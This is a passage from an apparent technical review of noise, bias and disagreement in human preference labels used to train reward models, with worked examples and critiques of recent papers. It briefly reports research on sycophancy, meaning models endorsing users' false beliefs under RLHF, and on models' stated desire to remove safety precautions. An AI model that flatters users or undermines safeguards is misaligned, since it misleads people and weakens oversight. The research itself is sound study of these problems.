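The analysis treats the language model's internal representations of the examples as two clusters of points on a high-dimensional sphere, one for each correct label. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error rate stays near zero until the flip rate gets close to 50%. The distance from 50% shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is the number of examples, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 makes it nearly eight times smaller. When the clusters overlap more, the data needed to withstand a flip rate e grow at least as fast as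 1/(1 − 2e)², apart from logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as in the simple calculation.

Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama models on two sets of statements, one about whether a model shows a desire to remove safety precautions and the other about whether it shows a willingness to make "acausal trades", an idea from decision theory. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. The models stayed accurate at higher flip rates on the statements about trades, whose clusters were further apart, than on those about safety precautions.

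Robustness to the flips also depended on the model. An 8-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions had the clusters furthest apart and was the most robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model had them closest together and was the least robust. The same noisy labels may therefore be enough for one model but not for another.

The mathematics covers only a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't apply to a model that trains long enough to memorise its labels. Recognising a behaviour in a short statement is also much simpler than comparing two chatbot answers, where the clusters may overlap far more.

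### Chess models that beat their teachers

If random errors cancel, a model can outperform the people who supplied its data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small language models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, all between players below a certain rating. The models never received the rules or a picture of the board.

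Two models, one trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and the other on games by players rated up to 1300, reached ratings of about 1500, but only at a low *temperature*. This setting controls how often a model picks less probable moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts the players would. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, while the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. A model that imitates the players exactly finds the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always plays the most common move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that exact imitation can't do better than the best player when every player is equally likely to have supplied each move, because the imitator's expected performance is then the average of the players'.

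Lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position, as estimated by the chess program Stockfish. Most of the gain came from a few positions where the improvement was much larger. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, and that different players make their mistakes in different positions.

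A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because these players' moves were less varied than those of lower-rated players, and they found less variety in positions common enough to compare. If stronger players tend to make the same mistakes, those mistakes become the most common moves, and the model learns to play them. The lower-rated players' errors were closer to random, so the model could remove more of them. The researchers also caution that removing errors is different from finding ideas that no human expert could have had.

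### How wrong can the teachers be?

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources. The team built a large set of facts about fictional people and places, then generated text from simulated experts who each believed some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest.

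In *skill denoising*, the experts' errors are independent. A model trained on data from 100 experts, each right about 20% of the facts, answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

A model trained on preference labels that were right only 20% of the time would learn the opposite of the truth. The fictional experts could be wrong that often because their errors were spread across many wrong answers. On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts gave the correct answer, and it was still the most common one. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so the labels must be right more than 50% of the time.

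The other two ways don't depend on errors cancelling. In *skill selection*, experts share misconceptions but write mostly about what they know, so correct statements outnumber wrong ones. With enough specialised experts, a model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. In *skill generalisation*, which was much harder, the model has to answer questions by combining facts that no single expert knows all of. A model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

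Preference data are closest to the denoising case, because raters judge the same kinds of answers and can't easily skip the pairs they don't understand. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent.

### Can a strong model learn from a weak one?

In a related effect, which researchers call *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a strong AI model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Burns and others found this in large language models.

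Averaging alone can't explain how a student model corrects errors in a weak model's labels. The weak model gives the same wrong label every time it sees the same input, so its errors are not random in the sense of classical test theory. The student can still correct them if they don't follow a pattern it can easily learn, which may be the case when it can represent a simple rule that fits most of the labels but not the mistakes.

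Recent theory supports this in simplified networks. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied a student network that is stronger than its teacher because it is wider. In the most favourable case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth would reduce the student's to a hundredth. They also found conditions under which the improvement is smaller or disappears. The result depends on when training stops and on what the networks have to learn.

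*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a simple image network teaching a more flexible one. With plenty of data, the student corrected the teacher's labels early in training, but more training could then make the student worse. With little data, the student fitted the labels closely, which was harmless or harmful depending on exactly how much data there was. Neither paper studied human raters, but both suggest that a student's advantage over its teacher can depend on stopping training in time.

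### Do noisy targets waste a larger sample?

Neuroscientists who try to predict people's abilities from brain scans face the same problem with noisy targets. In *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) added random noise to reliable measurements, including cognitive test scores and grip strength. They then measured how well a model could predict the noisy versions from resting brain activity.

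The model explained 23% of the variance in overall cognition scores when their reliability was about 0.9. When noise reduced the reliability to about 0.6, this fell to 12%. In the UK Biobank, a large British health study, more data always helped, but the gains were largest for reliable measurements. For predicting people's ages, data from 652 participants at a reliability of 0.81 gave about the same result as data from 4,450 participants at 0.49. Gell and colleagues conclude that only highly reliable data benefit fully from larger samples.

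That loss probably overstates how much the noise hurt the model's learning, because the researchers probably tested the model on noisy targets too. If so, the noise ceiling fell along with the reliability, which alone would reduce 23% to about 15% even if the model had learned just as much. The remaining drop, from 15% to 12%, is a rough estimate of how much less the model learned because of the noise.

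The same correction changes the comparison of the two age models. Each explained roughly 15% of the variance in its own target. Dividing by the reliability of each target gives about 18% of the variance in true age for the model from the 652 participants with reliable data, and about 30% for the model from the 4,450 with noisy data. By this estimate, the larger, noisier sample produced the better model, although the two appeared equally good before the correction.

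The flatter curves for unreliable measurements need to be interpreted with the same care. With a reliability of 0.49, any improvement shows up at less than half its size, so a curve can look as if it has levelled off while the model is still learning. Noise also slows learning, and with relationships this weak, even several thousand people may be too few to make up for it. Testing the model on a smaller set of careful measurements would show how much it has learned.

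### Judging a model when every label is imperfect

Testing a model is harder when it may be more accurate than the people who labelled the test. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, found a way to compare the model with its annotators even if nobody knows the correct answers. They estimate the highest accuracy the average annotator could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have. If the model's lowest possible accuracy is above the annotator's highest, the model is more accurate.

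The limit for annotators comes from how often they agree:

average annotator's accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between two annotators)

If each pair of responses has one correct answer, two annotators who are both right must agree. If each is right with probability a, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then both are right at least a² of the time. They therefore agree at least that often, so a is at most the square root of the agreement rate. Agreement in HH-RLHF is 63%, so the average annotator can be right on at most 79% of pairs.

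For the model, the lower limit on real accuracy is its accuracy against the annotators' combined labels. When a combined label is wrong, scoring against it counts a right answer as an error and a repeat of the mistake as correct. If the model gives the right answer on such items at least as often as it repeats the mistake, its measured accuracy can't be higher than its real accuracy.

Xu and colleagues applied this to published results on SNLI, a dataset in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average annotator's accuracy was at most 87.9%, or 90.4% by a more cautious calculation. The SemBERT model had scored 91.9%. Given the assumptions, Xu and colleagues were more than 99.9% confident that SemBERT was more accurate than the average annotator.

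For film reviews sorted into positive and negative, the best model also scored above the limit (97.1% against 93.9%), but the test set was smaller and the confidence was only 62%. When the reviews were sorted into five grades, the best model scored 59.1%, below the annotators' limit of 66.0%. The annotators weren't necessarily better, because the model's real accuracy could be higher than 59.1% and theirs lower than 66.0%. "Superhuman" here means better than one average annotator, which is a lower standard than beating a panel or an expert.

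Xu and colleagues checked their two assumptions on two tasks with known answers, such as identifying which colour appeared most often in a picture. They made 100 pictures for each task, and both assumptions held. But the models in this check seem to have learned from the computer-generated pictures rather than from the annotators' answers, so they had no chance to learn the annotators' mistakes.

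Developers train and test a reward model on the same kind of labels. If raters choose a worse answer because it is longer, a model that has learned to prefer long answers will often choose it too. Its measured accuracy may then exceed its real accuracy, and the method could wrongly classify it as superhuman because it repeats the raters' mistakes.

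## Which errors remain however many labels are collected?

Collecting more labels removes only errors that vary from one label to the next. A taste that nearly all raters share will remain, and so will a mistake that most people make on a certain kind of question. If nobody notices a flaw in an answer, extra labels contain no information about it.

### A shared bias can raise agreement

Suppose one answer in every pair is better by a reward gap of 1, and the better answer is longer in half of the pairs. If raters judge only quality, 73% of them choose the better answer. Now suppose every rater also likes length enough to add 2 to the longer answer's reward. When the better answer is longer, the gap grows to 3 and 95% choose it. When it is shorter, the gap becomes −1 and only 27% choose it.

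| | Raters judge only quality | Raters also favour length |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 61% | 76% |
| Noise ceiling | 73% | 84% |
| Score of a model that always picks the better answer | 73% | 61% |
| Score of a model that always picks the longer answer | 50% | 84% |

The bias makes the labels look more reliable. It raises agreement to 76%, as high as in any of the early papers on human feedback, and raises the noise ceiling to 84%. A model that always picks the longer answer reaches that ceiling, although it picks the better answer only half the time. A model that always picks the better answer scores 61%, so a developer comparing the two would discard the second. The ceiling correctly gives the best possible score against these labels, but it doesn't measure how well the labels track quality.

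More data also makes a slight bias easier to learn. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a bias that raises the chance of choosing one response from 50% to 53%. With 100 labels on such pairs, the random error is about 5 percentage points, which is enough to hide the bias, but with 10,000 labels it falls to 0.5 points and the bias is easy to detect. The paper is about biases that come from a rater's state, which would usually count as occasion noise but don't average out if the raters all work under the same conditions.

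Real preference data contain shared biases of this kind. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that length distorts people's judgements and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how this preference for agreement makes models endorse users' false beliefs. They point out that optimising a model against a reward can amplify this tendency but can't create it, so it must already be in the reward, which comes from the raters.

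### Labels cannot separate a shared bias from quality

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, extended the Bradley-Terry model to include each annotator's personal bias towards an attribute of the answers, such as length. They proved that, with enough labels, a developer can work out how much these biases differ between annotators, but not the average bias.

Suppose length has no real value, but one annotator's bias adds 1 to the reward of longer answers and another's adds 3. Each annotator's choice probabilities would be the same if length were worth 2 and the biases were −1 and +1, so no number of labels can distinguish these two cases.

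Ferrara and colleagues tested their method on answers signed with first names that suggest a gender and a race. They simulated 60 annotators, whose average bias towards the favoured names was about 1. Before training, the model was equally likely to use a favoured name or another one. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a favoured name to 96%, and their adjusted version of DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift.

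The correction worked because the researchers had specified which attribute to correct and had decided that the model should keep its original balance of names. Ferrara and colleagues describe the second choice as normative and not settled by the labels. That choice is easy for names, since a signature has no bearing on the quality of an answer, but harder for length, because a longer answer is sometimes more useful. With real annotators, the method removed about half of the extra length that DPO produced, and we can't determine from the labels whether that was too much or too little.

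### Errors concentrated on certain items

If every label has a 16% chance of being flipped, a model with enough data still learns which answers are better. Suppose instead that the chance is 10% on most pairs but 70% on the tenth of pairs that involve a popular misconception. The average is still 16%, but a model that can recognise the misconception pairs will learn the wrong answers to them, and more labels will only make it more confident. A model that can't tell them apart may do better, because it applies what it learned from the other pairs.

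A flip rate that varies between pairs does less harm if it stays below 50% for every pair, since the majority of raters is then right each time. Pan and colleagues argue that errors in preference data typically depend on the item, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training method that estimates each pair's flip probability from its content.

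*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on simulated walking and running robots. A program labelled pairs of movements, and the researchers flipped 10% to 40% of its labels. They either spread the flips evenly or concentrated them on certain pairs, such as those with similar movements or those where the reward model's predictions were least certain. Training included a filter designed to catch wrong labels.

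With 10% of labels flipped, concentrated errors led to worse final performance than evenly spread ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. With 40% flipped, a running robot scored 309 when the flips were evenly spread and only 2 when they fell on the pairs the reward model rated closest. But a walking robot did better when the errors fell on similar movements (360 against 120), probably because confusing two similar movements does little harm. Results varied a lot between runs, and each condition had only five runs.

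In the simulation's most damaging condition, every label on the closest pairs was wrong, as in Wu's swaps. A person who can't tell two movements apart will still choose the right one about half the time, so the simulation exaggerates the harm from uncertainty. It also used a limited number of labels, so it can't show what a robot would learn from an unlimited number.

Li and colleagues also used AI models to label the pairs. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model mislabelled 46% of pairs, mostly pairs of nearly identical images. A controller trained on its labels scored −201, far better than the −2,237 that resulted from flips spread evenly across pairs at the same rate. A larger model mislabelled only 7% of pairs, yet its labels led to a worse score than evenly spread flips did (−158 against −22). The larger model was tested in only one run, but error rate alone seems a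 poor guide to how harmful a set of labels is.

### Flaws that raters do not notice

Raters have limited time, and some flaws take effort to find. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds this to the Bradley-Terry model by replacing the reward gap with:

apparent gap = default + attention × true gap

The default is whatever sways a rater regardless of the true gap between the answers, such as their order or a fluent style. Attention is 0 if the rater misses the gap completely.

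Suppose one answer contains a subtle but serious error, so the true gap is 3. With attention at 1 and no default, 95% of raters choose the better answer. With attention at 0.1, only 57% do, and a reward model will score the answers as nearly equal. Finding out which answer is better then takes roughly 100 times as many labels, because the number grows with 1/attention². If the flawed answer is also more fluent, and its fluency adds a default of −0.5, the apparent gap is −0.2 and only 45% choose the better answer. Collecting more labels then strengthens the evidence for the flawed answer. With attention at 0, the labels contain no information about the error.

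Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard because the answers are close from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both can split raters evenly. A difference can also be hidden by a rater's lack of knowledge, since someone who doesn't know the facts may not notice that an answer gets them wrong. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, gives such gaps in knowledge as one reason reward models often weight length more than factual accuracy.

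Uneven attention can mislead a reward model even when most raters are right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. In it, 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, but 88% prefer B to C because C's flaws are obvious next to B. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B comes first because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. More labels on the same pairs wouldn't correct this error, because it comes from fitting one score per answer rather than from the labels themselves. Ranking the answers by how many pairs each wins by majority would correct it.

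Xing looked for such conflicts in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Giving each model a single score could not fully explain the votes. The part that no set of scores could fit was 4.2% of the total, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The effect is small, and Xing acknowledges that it could also arise from pooling different voters and questions.

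Xing suggests that response times could help to separate pairs that are nearly equal from pairs whose differences raters miss. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But the difference between the bars was always visible, whereas a rater who doesn't notice a factual error has no reason to answer faster or slower because of it.

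### Does human feedback set a floor on error?

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) offers a general theory of these limits. It treats people as a channel that turns the truth about an item into a label. Random noise and the rater's tastes alter the label, and some of the truth is lost because different answers can receive the same label.

The main theorem has three assumptions:

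- Everything the model learns about the truth comes through the human channel.
- Training finds the best possible fit to the human labels.
- The best fit to the human labels is not the best fit to the truth.

The model's error then can't fall below the gap between those two fits, whatever the size of the model or the dataset.

The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, which already states that a gap exists. That assumption holds when raters prefer longer answers, but not when errors are random and average zero, or when labels are randomly flipped at a rate below 50%. In those two cases, a model with enough data still learns the truth, so the gap is zero and there is no floor. Rodriguez Dominguez nevertheless describes the floor as the sum of three parts, including one from annotation noise. The theorem gives no reason to think that this part is above zero.

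A second argument uses the *data-processing inequality*, a result from information theory. Processing data can't add information, so a model can't learn more about the truth from its labels than they contain. But this limit applies to all the labels together, and each independent label adds information. One label with a 20% chance of error provides 0.28 bits of the 1 bit needed to know which answer is better, while the majority of 11 such labels is wrong only about 1% of the time. More labels fail to help only if the raters all make the same mistake, because the other ten labels then repeat the first.

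Rater bias lowers the quality of the chosen answer only if it changes which answer wins. This contradicts another of the paper's theorems, which states that optimising for biased raters always gives a worse result unless the bias is the same for every option. For example, if three answers are really worth 1, 2 and 3, and raters' bias adds 0, 1 and 2, the best answer still comes first.

The experiments on real preferences are too weak to support the theory. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and tested them on 300, with three runs each. Their accuracies were 40%, 43% and 44%, all below the 50% expected from guessing, whereas Wu's models reached about 67% on the same dataset. Mixing in scores from a small language model raised the accuracies to between 44% and 47%. Rodriguez Dominguez counts this as a benefit of extra information, but mixing in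 random numbers would also pull the accuracies up towards 50%. When the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 16,000, the largest model's accuracy rose from 35% to 46%. The last doubling added only about 1 point, but a plateau below 50% more likely reflects a problem with the experiment than a limit of human feedback.

### Checks that bypass the raters

Rodriguez Dominguez also argues that outside checks, such as running a program's code, can lower the floor or remove it. This claim is better supported, because a check adds any information about the truth that the labels lack. If every rater prefers a neatly written program with a bug, running the program can still expose the bug.

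The paper's demonstration uses pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. A scorer based on the human signal alone picked the correct solution 70% of the time. Weighting the human signal and an outside check equally raised this to 98%. The check alone scored 100%, which was guaranteed because it was the same answer key that graded the test.

Outside checks also have gaps, since a test suite covers only what its author thought to test. Shapira and colleagues note that if an automatic checker rewards the wrong behaviour, someone specified the checker incorrectly. When people disagree with a check, either the people or the check may be wrong.

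### The robot hand that people seemed to misjudge

In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared human choices with a task's programmed reward in two datasets about a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The choices contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other. Yang and colleagues call these annotations exceptionally noisy.

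Each dataset has only 100 pairs, according to *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023). If people had chosen by coin toss, at least 55 of their labels would contradict the reward about 18% of the time, and at least 60 would about 3% of the time. A count of 55 is therefore compatible with guessing. A count of 60 may be too, but if the excess over half is real, noise can't explain it, because guessing is wrong only half the time. People would have to be judging by a different standard from the reward.

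The labels come from *Preference Transformer* (2023), whose researchers watched pairs of three-second clips themselves and chose the one that was more helpful for the robot's goal. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes these labellers as experts with specific criteria. *Preference Transformer* prints the labelling instructions for several other robots but not for the hand. Under those instructions, the labellers had to mark down a falling robot even if it had travelled further. In one pair, the programmed reward favoured a four-legged robot that was closer to its goal, but the person chose the other clip because the first robot had flipped over.

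It was sensible for people to contradict the reward there, and such choices don't seem to have harmed training. With the paper's main method, robots trained on people's choices did about as well as those trained on choices computed from the reward. Training on people's choices gave average scores of 49 in mazes, 84 for walking and hopping, and 75 for robot arms, compared with 50, 80 and 78 for computed choices.

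Something similar may have happened with the pen. A person might prefer the clip in which the hand makes more progress, while the reward might be higher for the one in which the pen was already near its target. New raters with written criteria could test this explanation.

Yang and colleagues used the pen labels to train controllers, which scored 70 and 89 on a scale where an expert scores 100. These scores would be surprising if most of the labels were wrong, but the labels may have contributed little because the method also imitates recorded movements in the pen tasks. Training the same controllers on reversed labels would show how much the labels mattered.

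## When is disagreement between raters not noise?

The people who compared clips of the robot hand may have used a different standard from the one in the programmed reward. Two raters' standards can also differ, even when each rater applies their own consistently. Whether we should count their disagreement as error depends on what the ratings are meant to measure.

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, score five chatbot answers from 1 to 7 on Monday. They score them again on Thursday without remembering their first scores.

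| Answer | Ana, Monday | Ana, Thursday | Ben, Monday | Ben, Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Each rater's two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, while either of Ana's sets correlates at only 0.6 with either of Ben's. Much of the difference comes from answer C, which Ben likes more than Ana does on both days.

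If a developer wants to know what people in general think, Ben's fondness for C is an error, because most other raters wouldn't share it. The true score is then the average over everyone in the pool, and one rating has a reliability of 0.6. If the developer wants to predict Ben's own view, his fondness for C is part of the true score, and the reliability is 0.8. The noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation a model can reach with a single rating, is √0.6, or 0.77, for a model that predicts the same score for an answer whoever the rater is, and √0.8, or 0.89, for a model that takes account of who is rating.

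On these figures, 60% of the variance comes from views that people share, 20% from personal taste and 20% from changes between days. Averaging ratings from many people removes both the taste and the daily changes, but averaging Ben's ratings from many days removes only the daily changes. The reliability of his average as a measure of the shared view therefore can't rise above 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

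*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested how well experts agree when mistakes could be dangerous. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 invented messages from users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or compulsions. Three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then separately rated all 360 responses on eight five-point scales, including empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm.

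The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a response set out the AI's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raised these figures to only 0.223 and 0.556. Disagreement was greatest over responses that might reinforce hallucinations (an average deviation of 0.602 points) or support suicidal thoughts (0.598), followed by self-harm (0.566), and was smallest for ADHD (0.461). In the paper's abstract, suicide and self-harm are listed as the areas of greatest disagreement, although disagreement over hallucinations was slightly greater.

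Krippendorff's alpha was below zero on four scales, but clearly below zero only on the scale for the AI's limits (−0.203). Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. A simpler explanation is that some psychiatrists scored more severely than others. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither had ranked any response above another. Similarly, Expert C gave 92% of responses a 2 on this scale, while Expert A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5.

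Interviews after the rating showed why. Expert C gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The psychiatrists' general outlooks differed too. Expert A first considered whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B looked for responses that would keep the person engaged and lead them to seek help, while Expert C looked for responses that took account of the user's culture and circumstances.

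Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. They doubt that more discussion would help, because the psychiatrists would have to give up defensible positions to agree. They also object that averaging produces scores that match no psychiatrist's judgement.

The scale for the AI's limits gives the best evidence that disagreement can be more than noise, since Expert C's scores fit the rule that expert described, and hundreds of 2s are too many to be occasional slips. Clearer instructions might still have closed much of the gap. If the scale had specified whether a response needs an explicit reminder, the two experts could have given the same scores even if they disagreed about whether the reminder should be required.

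The results for harm are harder to interpret. According to the paper's methods, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in its results, high harm scores mean more harm. Expert C's harm scores averaged over 4.7. If 5 means safe, Expert C was the most lenient judge of harm, which doesn't fit the paper's description of Expert C as consistently strict. In that case, reliability on these scales could be low partly because the responses differed so little, since the psychiatrists would have considered most of them fairly safe.

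The study also had only one psychiatrist for each school of thought, so it can't show whether others who put safety first would rate as Expert A did. All three trained in the United States, and a different three might have agreed much more or much less. Each rated each response only once, so there is no way to tell how much of the remaining disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent. The interviews can't settle this, because people can give sensible reasons for choices they never made, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed. Jafari and colleagues call the study an existence proof that other panels need to replicate.

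### The case for averaging

A system often has to make one decision for everyone. For example, a website either removes a comment or leaves it up, and the majority's choice satisfies the most people, whatever their reasons for disagreeing. Averaging also works when there are too few labels per person to model each rater individually.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort labelling tasks by how much the answer depends on who is labelling. If two people count how often a name appears in a document and get different totals, at least one of them has made a mistake. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on personal experience and beliefs, so Kraus and Kroll would keep the disagreement. They warn, however, that people make careless errors on these tasks too, and that treating every label as equally valid preserves those errors.

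A reward model may also learn very little from pairs that divide people. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons between summaries. The model trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement learned slowest and was clearly the least accurate. But the most accurate model was trained on a mixture of agreement levels, not on the pairs with the highest agreement. Throwing out every disputed pair would therefore lose useful information, perhaps because a model learns only obvious differences from undisputed pairs.

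### The case for modelling disagreement

Suppose three psychiatrists rate two replies to a suicidal user. The first reply gets scores of 4, 4 and 4, and the second gets 5, 5 and 2. Both average 4, so the average alone gives a developer no reason to choose between them. But the developer might reasonably refuse to use the second because one psychiatrist considers it poor.

Researchers use the term *human label variation* for disagreement that comes from real ambiguity or from differences between people, rather than from carelessness or misunderstood instructions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that datasets should preserve this variation, because reducing every item to one label erases differences in people's values.

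Pressing raters to agree can also make their labels meaningless. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who focused on high agreement when classifying television violence. They achieved it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how often people disagree about chatbot answers and why. They used two datasets with several raters per pair of answers and ignored pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Raters favoured different answers on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to identify likely causes, and often found more than one. Differences in length were the most common cause (38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample), while errors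 contributed to 14% and 24%. They conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual taste.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers without asking the raters. Even when two answers differ greatly in length, raters may disagree about them for another reason or by chance. Some raters might have chosen the other answer if they had judged the same pair again.

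An ordinary reward model can't represent a split like this. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred both when everyone finds the two equally good and when half the raters strongly prefer one and half the other. A *distributional reward model* predicts a spread of rewards for each answer as well as an average. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a reward difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie and one of more than 1.5 as a strong preference.

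Suppose the average difference between two answers is zero. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split equally between the two answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well reward models could tell a pair of answers that strongly divided raters from a pair on which they agreed. The ordinary models they trained picked out the divisive pair 44% to 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Their distributional models did so 58% to 65% of the time and predicted which answer people preferred about as well as the ordinary models did. A developer who used a distributional model to find controversial answers would still miss many of them.

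Jafari and colleagues recommend, among other methods, *jury learning*. A model learns to predict how individual annotators would label an item, and the developer decides which kinds of annotators sit on a simulated jury. The developer therefore chooses explicitly whose judgement counts, whereas with ordinary averaging that depends on who happened to do the labelling.

### Removing a person's own inconsistency

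To judge whether disagreement is worth modelling, researchers need to know how much of it is stable. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that removes people's inconsistency with themselves before measuring their disagreement with others. It estimates each person's *primary label*, the one they would give most often if they judged an item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

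The first step is to estimate p, the chance that a label differs from the person's primary label, using the same calculation that gave 20% for the three-day retest. Gordon and colleagues apply this calculation to each group of items with similar levels of disagreement. In a dataset of online comments, when 55% to 60% of all labels for a comment were "toxic", people who judged it again contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives a p of about 18%.

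The second step works backwards from the labels. If s is the share of people who really consider a comment toxic, then:

observed share of "toxic" labels = s × (1 − p) + (1 − s) × p

When six out of ten labels are "toxic" and p is 18%, s is about 65%. The method then scores a classifier against labels in these proportions instead of against the single majority label. A classifier that labels this comment toxic is right for 65% of people and wrong for the rest.

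This lowered the reported scores, measured by *ROC AUC*, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen acceptable one. A trained classifier's score fell from 0.973 to 0.726. Even a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority verdict fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.734. Without the correction for raters' inconsistency with themselves, it would have fallen to 0.697, so that inconsistency explains only about an eighth of that larger drop. About half of all "toxic" verdicts were on comments that most people found acceptable.

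Gordon and colleagues describe the majority classifier's scores as the best any classifier could achieve. This is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, which also improves with finer distinctions between comments. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would have a higher ROC AUC than one that outputs only yes or no, but it would still score below 1.0 because people disagree about individual comments.

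The method changes little where people mostly agree. The majority classifier kept an accuracy of 99.7% in deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, but fell to 62.6% in judging the credibility of news articles.

The researchers checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times. The estimated slip rate of 11.2% was close to the observed 10.1%. However, the correction closed only about a quarter of the gap between accuracy measured on single labels and on each person's most frequent label.

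For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues look for patterns shared by similar annotators and treat labels that don't fit as slips. This method can greatly overestimate the slip rate. For a dataset of web pages rated for adult content, it gave a rate of 23%, while repeated labels gave only 5%. Someone with a firm but unusual opinion can look inconsistent when compared only with similar people.

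### Why the same person has to judge again

Suppose 70% of raters choose answer A over answer B. This could happen because every rater has a 70% chance of choosing A, or because 70% of raters would always choose A and the other 30% would always choose B. If each rater judges the pair only once, the results look identical, and two raters agree 58% of the time in both cases (0.7² + 0.3²).

If each person judges the pair twice, people with a slight leaning repeat their choice 58% of the time, while people with fixed preferences repeat it every time. A *personalised reward model*, which tries to predict what one person prefers, can't exceed 70% accuracy if everyone merely leans towards A, but it could reach 100% if the preferences are fixed.

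Retests also show how accurately a personalised model could predict real labels. Even a model that perfectly captured each person's tastes would match only 68% to 80% of their choices on pairs like those in the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

Without repeated judgements, a developer can easily mistake chance for a real preference. Suppose someone who doesn't care about length judges five pairs, each with a long answer and a short one. They have a 37.5% chance of choosing the same length at least four times, and a model that didn't allow for chance would treat that as a clear preference for long or short answers.

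Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, reduces this risk by pulling each person's estimated scoring habits towards the average. The weight given to the person's own data is:

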